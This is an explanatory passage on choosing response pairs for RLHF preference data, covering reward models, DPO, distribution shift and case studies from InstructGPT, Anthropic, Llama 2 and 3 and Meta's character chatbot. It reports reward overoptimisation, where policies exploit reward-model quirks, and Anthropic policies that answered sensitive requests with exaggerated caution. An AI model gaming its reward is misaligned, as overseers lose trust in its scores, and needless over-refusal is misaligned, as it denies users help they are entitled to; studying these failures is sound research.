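# Choosing which model responses to compare when collecting preference data

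## How a pair of responses becomes a training signal

Preference data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled to show which response is better. Developers use them to train language models when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. A chatbot user who picks one of two replies shown side by side produces such a label, though paid annotators produce most of the data behind the popular models. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was behind ChatGPT's success and is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes how developers also fine-tune models on example answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

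The choice of where to get a pair's two responses limits what a model can learn from the labels, because each label is a judgement about two particular texts, and the trained model will write different ones.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The model assigns a probability to every possible response, and in this role it is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Sampling from the policy twice gives two different responses. Response A is a short, correct account of how air scatters sunlight, while response B is longer and friendlier but attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. An annotator reads both and picks A, which makes A the "chosen" response and B the "rejected" one.

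The pair joins many thousands of others as training data for a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The policy then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of the responses that scored well. In this last stage, the reward model's scores replace annotators' judgments on responses that no annotator has read.

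OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, set the pattern for this pipeline. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote model answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked sampled responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the rankings trained the reward model. PPO ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. During PPO the policy did not receive the bare reward r but

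r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy makes a response much more probable than it was at the start, and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves some variety in what the policy writes.

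### From a choice to a score

Annotators supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

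Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form. Two responses with equal rewards split opinion evenly, and the difference in reward is the log odds of the preference. To fit a reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

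−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The annotator picked A, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31. The correction to the scores would also have been larger, because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. That is 0.27 when the annotator picks A and 0.73 when the annotator picks B.

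If a hundred people labelled this pair and 73 of them picked A, the average loss would be lowest with A's score almost exactly 1 above B's, and training would settle there. A single label on its own would drive the two scores apart without limit. The rest of the data keeps the gap finite, because similar responses sometimes win and sometimes lose.

Real labels often conflict. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same difference in reward, that difference would be about 1.6 under the Bradley-Terry model, and each annotator would pick the better response about 84% of the time. These figures only indicate a rough scale, because real pairs range from easy to nearly impossible to judge.

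The Bradley-Terry model is also an approximation. It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with a pairwise model, which reads both responses at once and outputs a probability directly. Both had the same starting model and training data. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better response, the Bradley-Terry model scored 99.4% on ordinary chat and the pairwise model 98.3%, but on reasoning the pairwise model led by 94.7% to 86.4%. Some of that lead may come from seeing the two responses together rather than from dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. Single-score models remain standard, partly because reinforcement learning needs a number for one response at a time.

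### What the labels leave open

In *Preference Data*, the chapter of his book on collecting comparisons, Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives the annotator saw. The label is the same whether both responses are wrong or both are excellent.

The loss has the same limitation because it depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt, even a different one for each prompt, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalty above. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. OpenAI set the arbitrary constant in InstructGPT's scores by shifting them so that the contractors' own written answers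 averaged zero.

A more serious problem is that the loss doesn't constrain the scores of responses that never appear in the data. Suppose a third answer to the sky question, C, is confident, well formatted and wrong, and has never been compared with anything. C doesn't appear in the loss, so scores of −5 and +50 fit the labels equally well. If an annotator then compares C with a fourth answer, D, the label constrains the difference between their scores, but both scores could still rise or fall together by any amount relative to A and B. Putting all four on one scale requires a comparison between the two pairs, such as A against C.

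A neural reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so a comparison between A and B also affects the score of C, which it would not do if each response were scored independently. What the model learns from A and B carries over to C to the extent that C shares features with them. For responses similar to the labelled ones, this works well enough for RLHF to be useful. For less similar responses, the score is an extrapolation that no label has checked, but the reinforcement-learning stage still raises the probability of high-scoring responses, whether or not their scores are right. The choice of pairs to label therefore determines which of the reward model's scores can be trusted.

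### Training the policy on the pairs directly

The same pairs can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of the PPO stage, high reward minus the penalty, and work out which policy would achieve it best. For that policy, the reward of a response equals β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison that term cancels, which leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

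−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs. Each step makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the steps are larger on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. In the ideal case, DPO arrives at the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this depends on an implicit assumption. Basic DPO samples no new responses during training, so the policy learns only from the responses in the pairs.

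### On-policy and off-policy

Much of the argument about where responses should come from depends on the meaning of "on-policy", which has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, on-policy learning updates a model with responses sampled from its current version (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). All other responses are off-policy, including human-written answers, other models' outputs and the model's own responses from before earlier updates. The responses that PPO samples and scores during training are on-policy in this sense, or very nearly. Human preference pairs rarely are, because annotators need days or weeks to label them, and once training on those labels begins, the policy starts to move away from the version that wrote the responses.

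People who work with preference data therefore use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert uses it for responses from the current family of models, typically from a recent checkpoint (a saved version) of the model in training. By this definition, pairs from last week's checkpoint count as on-policy, unlike pairs from a competitor's chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish both meanings of "on-policy" from "online". A method is offline if it uses a fixed dataset and online if it keeps gathering new data during training. For example, a fixed set of pairs sampled from the starting model is offline, but still on-policy in the loose sense. Gathering new comparisons of another company's models during training would be online and off-policy.

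*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) measured how often a policy assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to outside ones. For 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from a range of models, it compared two of the dataset's responses with two that the starting policy wrote. The policy gave its own response the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two sorts of response therefore differ but overlap. For the model at the bottom of that range, the outside response was more probable in about one comparison in six.

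Lambert says practitioners assume that on-policy pairs are preferable when collecting data, and concedes that the need for them is not well documented. In support, he cites *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). One of its main findings addresses a related question, which is what model the reward model should be trained from. When the reward model's lineage differed from the policy's, results after PPO could fall sharply, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. This is good evidence that the reward model and the policy should be closely related, but weaker evidence about where the responses in the pairs should come from.

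### Four decisions

Anyone who sets up a collection of preference data has to settle four things:

- which models write the candidate responses;
- how to sample from those models;
- which of the resulting responses to put in front of the annotator;
- how often to replace the source models with newer ones.

InstructGPT and Llama 2, Meta's openly released model family, differed on several of these. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from the supervised models, which had only been trained to imitate human answers, and a smaller share used responses from models already trained with PPO. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, drew the two responses in each pair from two variants of their model. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to make the responses more diverse.

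OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Each pair takes little annotation work this way, but pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together instead. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and compared just two responses to each, because the team wanted as many different prompts as possible. The team collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches.

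Touvron and colleagues stated that their reward model had to learn preferences about Llama 2-Chat's outputs specifically. They still mixed in off-policy pairs from public datasets of other models' responses, saw no harm from them in their experiments, and kept them in the hope that they would help the reward model generalise.

Accounts as detailed as these two are rare. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes in the 2026 edition of his book that no open model has released fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons he names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Cost is one obstacle, since a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Dong and colleagues could not afford human feedback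 during training, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it as the labeller. With a simulated labeller, a researcher can change the source of the responses and hold everything else fixed, which is hard to do with paid annotators. But the simulated labeller also has blind spots, and a policy trained on its labels can pick them up without any drop in the score the labeller assigns.

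## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the policy improves

A reward model learns from responses that annotators have already compared. It then scores new responses while reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. Researchers call the resulting change in the responses it scores "distribution shift". Some shift is unavoidable because the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change the policy's responses.

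### How a good fit becomes a bad guide

Suppose the starting policy writes answers of middling quality, and the reward model learns which features separate the better ones from the worse. After some reinforcement learning, most of the policy's answers resemble what used to be its best few per cent, and some resemble nothing in the data. The reward model's scores for these answers are mostly extrapolation, but they guide the rest of the training because these are the answers the policy now writes.

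A toy example shows why more labels on the starting policy's responses may not help. Suppose people's real reward for an answer of L hundred words is 4L − L², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. The reward model can only learn a straight line, so it can't represent this peak. The starting policy writes answers of 50 and 150 words, with real rewards of 1.75 and 3.75, so under the Bradley-Terry model people pick the longer one with probability σ(2), or 88%. A line that rises by 2 for every hundred words predicts this probability exactly.

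Training the policy against that line makes its answers longer. Once it writes answers of 250 and 350 words, the real rewards are 3.75 and 1.75, and people pick the shorter answer 88% of the time. The reward model still predicts an 88% chance that they will pick the longer one. Adding a million more comparisons between 50-word and 150-word answers would leave the slope the same. Training the reward model on comparisons between 250-word and 350-word answers alone would reverse the slope, and an equal mixture of the two kinds would produce a flat line, since no straight line fits both.

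*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general argument, which assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while the responses change, and that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces those preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data, the parameters that best fit preferences on the first policy's responses will then generally not be the best fit on a later policy's responses. Because the reward model's errors affect the policy updates, training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

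Real reward models are large neural networks, which could easily learn a peak in length if the data showed one. Their bigger problem is probably the scarcity of labels in the new region. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the error of the whole procedure, with a separate term for the mismatch between the responses the reward model was trained on and the policy's own. More preference data can improve the reward model's fit to the kind of responses it was trained on, and data closer to the policy's responses can reduce the mismatch. The theory does not yet show how to divide a labelling budget between the two.

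Every reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and training draws the policy towards the overrated ones. Eventually the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call "overoptimisation". *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes to keep updating the reward model during policy training, using the policy's latest responses, which the reward model itself sorts into positive and negative examples. This needs no annotators, but errors that the reward model makes confidently could presumably persist.

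Accuracy can also fall because a better policy may write responses that are closer to one another in quality. If two responses differ by only 0.2 in real reward, people pick the better one 55% of the time, so a reward model's expected accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 55%. New labels help with unfamiliar responses, but they can't raise this limit.

### Accuracy batch by batch at Meta

Accuracy here means the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score, so guessing yields 0.5. It has some bearing on how good the final model is. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label sampled responses to the same 8,000 prompts and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous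 models. Of the measures they tried, accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of about 0.77. The study covered only nine reward models. Its test pairs came from 20 other models, so the correlation does not depend on measuring accuracy on the trained policy's own responses.

The most direct public measurement of reward model accuracy over successive batches of comparisons comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team repeatedly gathered new conversations, asked annotators to compare replies, and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. For "static" comparisons, annotators read a finished conversation and judged its last reply. For "interactive" comparisons, they chatted with the character and judged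 the replies turn by turn.

The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches from late 2024. The first figure in each cell is for static chats and the second for interactive chats.

| Newest batch in the training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
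| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

On static chats, the September reward model's accuracy is 0.725 on its own batch and between 0.56 and 0.58 on the three later ones. On interactive chats, its accuracy starts at 0.608 and drops to between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than chance. The November model's accuracy on the static December batch is 0.619, and adding that batch to the training data raises it to 0.742. Accuracy on interactive chats rises by the same 12.3 points, from 0.546 to 0.669.

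The later batches do not seem to be inherently harder. On static chats, the December model scores between 0.735 and 0.754 on all four batches, so training on the new batch could fix the earlier models' lower accuracy. Accuracy on the old batches stayed level or rose slightly after training on the new data.

Each batch seems to have had peculiarities that a reward model could learn only from that batch. The September model loses its accuracy on the next batch, less than four weeks later, and then does no worse on a batch from the end of December. If gradual drift of the policy explained the whole pattern, accuracy should have declined gradually too.

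They could have come from several things besides the policy. The prompts came largely from live traffic, so they changed with the users and the characters those users liked. The team revised the annotation questions as the product changed, although Nie and colleagues say they kept the guidelines as consistent as they could. The ninth and tenth versions introduced image generation. The team also drew alternative replies from a pool of models and produced some with special rewriting prompts, so not all the replies came from the latest policy.

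The paper also doesn't describe how the team separated test pairs from training pairs. The reward model is unlikely to have memorised the test pairs, as a 70-billion-parameter model would probably score well above 0.74 on pairs it had memorised. But if training and test pairs shared conversations, characters or annotators, the figures for a model's own batches would be too high. The table is good evidence that a reward model can lose accuracy within weeks in a live product, though it can't show how much of that loss came from changes in the policy.

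Noisy labels also make these results harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Training on these pairs raised accuracy from 66.8% to as much as 71.0% on test pairs where all three agreed. With one annotator's label picked at random, the gain was at most 1.2 points. Some of the low interactive figures may therefore reflect disagreement among annotators, though those labels did contain something to learn, since the December model reached 0.669.

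Before releasing a new version of the chat model, the team checks how often its reward models prefer the new version's replies to the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on user traffic. For version 12, it jumped to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal test traffic. In a week-long trial with users, engagement among active users dropped by 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had started producing replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

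In a chat product, the prompts change with the policy too, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model, the first on conversations with the latest version and the second on conversations with earlier versions. Users of the first copy had 10.6% greater depth of engagement. The experiment varied only the prompts used for policy training, not the labelled pairs, but it suggests that on-policy preference data should include conversations with the current model as well as replies from it.

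### OpenAI's first test of fresh labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on human choices and warned of a "large distributional shift" if the policy moved far from its starting point. To test a remedy, they compared offline and online data collection. In the offline condition, labellers saw only the original model's outputs. In the online condition, the team kept sending labellers new samples from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

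The remedy made almost no difference on two style tasks, in which the policy continued an excerpt from a book either in a positive tone or with vivid description. With 5,000 labels per condition, the online policy won 50% of comparisons for tone and 52% for description. On summaries, with 60,000 labels per condition, it won 64% for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and 65% for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.

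Ziegler and colleagues suspect that online and offline data collection performed about equally well on the style tasks because those tasks need so little data. A pretrained language model can already tell cheerful text from gloomy text, so it needs only a few labels to learn which feature to reward. That would fit the mechanism, since cheerfulness looks much the same in the starting model's text and the trained policy's. Summaries can go wrong in many more ways, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

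The summarisation result is somewhat uncertain because training runs varied a lot and the team could not afford to repeat them with human labellers. On the Reddit posts, the online policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons, which suggests how much a single run depended on chance. The team also said that the online advantage on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, might be largely noise.

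A second difficulty was that the labels rewarded copying. In the online policies' summaries, 71% of sentences for the Reddit posts and 98% for the news articles were copied from the source, yet labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The team thought that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to judge accuracy. The speed of online collection had made quality control harder, and nobody noticed this habit in time. Fresh labels can therefore keep a reward model's predictions close to its labellers' preferences while still teaching it their shortcuts. For later work, the team recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs.

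### Anthropic's weekly retraining

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each turn. They first checked whether the reward model's scores were calibrated, meaning that people prefer one reply to another as often as the difference in score predicts. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated on replies from the same sources as its training data.

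When the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: sophisticated replies are harder to judge, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be less accurate on pairs with similar scores, so this result alone does not establish that calibration fails at high scores.

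Comparing the reward model's predictions with people's choices gave better evidence. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different stages of training, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A snapshot that leads another by 174 Elo points, equivalent to one unit of reward-model score, is preferred 73% of the time. The reward model considerably overestimated how strongly people would prefer the trained policy to its starting point.

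A significant part of that overestimate came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy added one reply to a dialogue that other models had written, but with crowdworkers it continued a dialogue it had helped to write. The rest could come from real errors in the reward model or from wrongly assuming that score differences can be added. For example, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, people may still prefer A to C by less than 4.

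Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only the first. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored it higher than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The test can miss much of the overoptimisation, since both halves of the data came from the same source models and had the same gaps.

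One of those gaps came from how the team collected data on harmful requests. The team asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so conversations got worse as they went on and the data contained almost no thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but very little about what a good reply looks like. Policies from an earlier stage of the project pushed their harmlessness scores to the upper edge of the range covered by the reward model's training data. They began to answer anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, such as telling users to seek therapy at the first sign of displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

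The data also held too few comparisons between high-scoring replies in general. To fill that gap and keep the reward model up to date as the policy improved, Bai and colleagues used what they call "iterated online" training. Meta later gave much the same reason for gathering Llama 2's comparisons weekly. Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch. Over about five weeks this added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the initial model and the 52,000 collected by generating several replies, usually 16, and showing crowdworkers the one that an early reward model scored highest.

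The new replies added high-quality examples that the earlier data lacked. The final reward model scored the best-of-several data higher than the initial data, and the online data higher still. Its accuracy on held-out pairs fell across the same three sets, from 74% to 70% to 67%. It had been trained on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the whole decline, though the online comparisons were the fewest. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. Meta's static figures showed no such decline once the reward model had been trained on every batch, which suggests that the increase in difficulty depends on the product and on how the pairs are made.

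To test whether the online data improved the policy, Anthropic trained two reward models on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 of each of the three kinds, including online data. Anthropic then trained a policy with each reward model, using the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model.

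This is stronger evidence than the 2019 experiment on style and summaries, because it concerns a general assistant and rules out dataset size as an explanation. Other explanations remain possible. Each run took some of its training prompts from its own comparison data, so the prompts differed too. The crowdworkers had also changed over the project, and the researchers thought the quality of the crowdworkers' work had probably improved. Two thirds of the mixed data did not come from the online models, so the result supports adding comparisons of better replies but doesn't show that those replies must come from the current policy.

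However, Anthropic trained reward models almost entirely on comparisons involving replies from 52-billion-parameter models, and policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved when trained against them. Training was less stable for the smaller policies, which the researchers attributed to how little the reward models had been trained on small models' replies. A reward model can evidently be useful somewhat outside its training data, and how far probably depends on how strongly the policy is optimized against it.

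### A mismatch in the reward model itself

Malik and colleagues compared reward models in two settings, one where the policy is fixed and one where it changes. In the first, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned only on example answers, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one, a method called best-of-N sampling. A reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks.

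For the second, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows the ranges for four groups of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on data that includes the Tulu preference mix | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
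| Two built on Tulu, trained only on the Skywork preference mix | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu that score poorly on the benchmark | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama were the most accurate on the starting policy's responses, but training with them produced some of the worst policies. Two of the three resulting policies were barely better than the starting policy. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point did not close the gap. Among the nine well-matched reward models, large differences in benchmark score had almost no effect on results after PPO. A reward model's accuracy on responses from a fixed policy evidently doesn't capture everything that matters once training changes the policy, and distribution shift is a plausible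 explanation.

Malik and colleagues varied which model the reward model was built from and which data mixture it was trained on. They never varied the source of the compared responses alone, although Lambert cites their result for on-policy pairs and they themselves speak of "on-policy" and "off-policy" reward models. The Skywork and Tulu mixtures differ in their prompts, responses and labels, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mixture.

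All three Llama-based reward models were trained on data that included the Tulu mixture, which contains responses from the Tulu model that PPO started from. Their training data therefore included some on-policy pairs, but they still did worse than the two Tulu-based reward models trained on Skywork data alone. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured text from their own base model or its relatives, whichever data they were trained on. This bias may partly explain the result. To measure how the source of the pairs affects accuracy, one would need two reward models with the same base, prompts and labeller, one trained on the policy's own responses and the other on another model's.

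## Collecting comparisons in rounds

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to work in rounds, as Anthropic did over five weeks in 2022. In each round, people compare the latest policy's responses, and developers then retrain the reward model and the policy. A year later, Meta did this over a longer period for Llama 2 and published detailed figures on its batches.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

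Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because the team kept adding annotators, who also got faster with practice. The team also deliberately collected more long conversations, which made the examples longer. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones as the model improved.

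The table shows five of the batches. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the token count covers the prompt, any earlier conversation and the response.

| Batch | Comparisons | Total so far | New batch as share of total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 41% | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 30% | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 21% | 724 |
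| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% | 1,008 |

The share matters because the team trained its reward models on old and new comparisons together. If the 14 batches had been equal, the last would have made up 7% of the total. Because the batches kept growing, it made up 18%, and the last four weeks together supplied 55%. The team kept every batch, but most of what the final reward models learned from Meta's own data still came from late in the project.

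The team used these batches to produce five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or one for roughly every three weeks of labels. Up to V4, it trained them only by rejection sampling. In this method, the latest model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the policy trains on that answer as if a person had written it. After V4, the team also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced. It used rejection sampling only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on that model's selected answers. Each version started again from the base model.

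With the details of the training methods left out, the loop looks like this:

**Start** with a policy π₀ that has trained on example answers, and an empty collection D of comparisons.

**For each round** k = 1, 2, 3, …

1. Give annotators access to the latest policy, πₖ₋₁, or to close variants of it.
2. Have them write prompts and choose between two responses to each. Call the result batch Dₖ.
3. Set aside 1,000 examples from Dₖ as a test set and add the rest to D.
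4. Train a reward model rₖ on D.
5. Train a new policy πₖ to score well under rₖ.
6. Compare πₖ with πₖ₋₁, and use πₖ in the next round if it is better.

In practice the steps overlap. Annotators at Llama 2 delivered a batch every week, whether or not a new policy was ready.

Llama 2 is often cited for the rule in its first step, which was to gather fresh comparisons using the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat before each new round of tuning. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is never exposed to the new kind of response. The passage gives no measurement of this loss. The team could have measured it by scoring an early reward model on test examples from a late batch, but the published accuracy figures combine all the test sets. Accuracy in those figures was still rising as the team added weeks of data. Each week brought newer comparisons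 as well as more of them, so we can't tell from the rise which of the two helped. The batch-by-batch figures from Meta's character chatbot, published in 2026, come much closer to measuring the loss.

Touvron and colleagues had two ways of catching a bad round. When a new version was ready, they sampled responses from both it and its predecessor in the next batch of annotation, so the annotators' choices also tested whether the new version was better. They also checked for overoptimisation with a second reward model, trained on a range of public datasets. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and the team suggested that the repeated updates may have prevented it.

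For V3, the team trained the policy only on the best answers sampled from V2. V3 was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. In later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures. The problem came from the answers that the policy imitated, not the comparisons used to train the reward model, but it still shows that relying only on the newest samples can make a model lose an ability that nobody is checking for.

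### Which batches later projects keep

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of data collection and training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far. It then trained the policy with DPO, mostly on the latest batches, whose responses came from the best models of the previous rounds. In both cases, it left out pairs that annotators had rated nearly equal.

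Meta says it uses recent batches in DPO because their responses are closer to what the policy in training would write. A reward model has to rank good and bad responses of many kinds, so an old comparison between two mediocre answers can still be useful for training it. DPO uses each pair to change the policy's own probabilities, so if the policy already writes better answers than either response in an old pair, raising the probability of the "chosen" one may do little good. This reasoning is plausible, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has no experiment that compares recent batches with the full collection.

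Later rounds differed from early ones in their prompts as well as in the quality of the model's answers. As the model improved, Meta asked annotators for more complex prompts in the areas where the model still lagged. For tool use, such as searching the web or running code, annotators started with single exchanges, moved on to conversations, and finally judged tasks with several steps. Keeping the old batches preserves the simple requests, which users will still make.

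Meta's character chatbot project likewise kept every batch of comparisons for its reward models. For each new version of the policy, Nie and colleagues rebuilt the set of best-scoring answers using the most recent user conversations. They relied on DPO much less than Llama 3 did, and did most of the policy training with reinforcement learning. They used DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, on a small set of pairs that included preference data from Llama 3.1.

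Nie and colleagues say old and new batches worked well together because their annotation guidelines were consistent. If the guidelines change, old comparisons may need to be dropped regardless of which model wrote the responses. After version 12 of the chatbot began to overuse emojis, the team changed both the guidelines and the mix of data, and the number of emojis fell over the next three versions. If annotators used to favour emojis and have now been told to mark them down, old and new labels contradict each other, and a reward model trained on both will learn a preference somewhere in between. It may be better to relabel or remove the affected pairs than to discard a whole batch.

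### Old comparisons or only the newest

None of these projects tested its choice against the alternative, which with human annotators would mean running the whole sequence of rounds more than once. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the sequences instead in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The reward models trained on its labels had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others.

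In each round, the policy from the previous round generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeller chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They did this for four rounds and repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds. The simulated labeller can score any response, so they could track the policy's "real" quality throughout training, as well as its score from the reward model used in training.

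They plotted both against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y that the policy π writes.

The KL divergence is the average of PPO's penalty term before it is multiplied by β. It is measured in nats, and at 200 nats the policy's typical response is about e^200 times as probable as it was at the start.

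The main experiment compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: pooling every batch, using only the newest batch, or drawing a sample from all the batches so far. By the fourth round, pooling gave 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods kept the number at 1,000. In these runs, the policy restarted from its original starting point each round.

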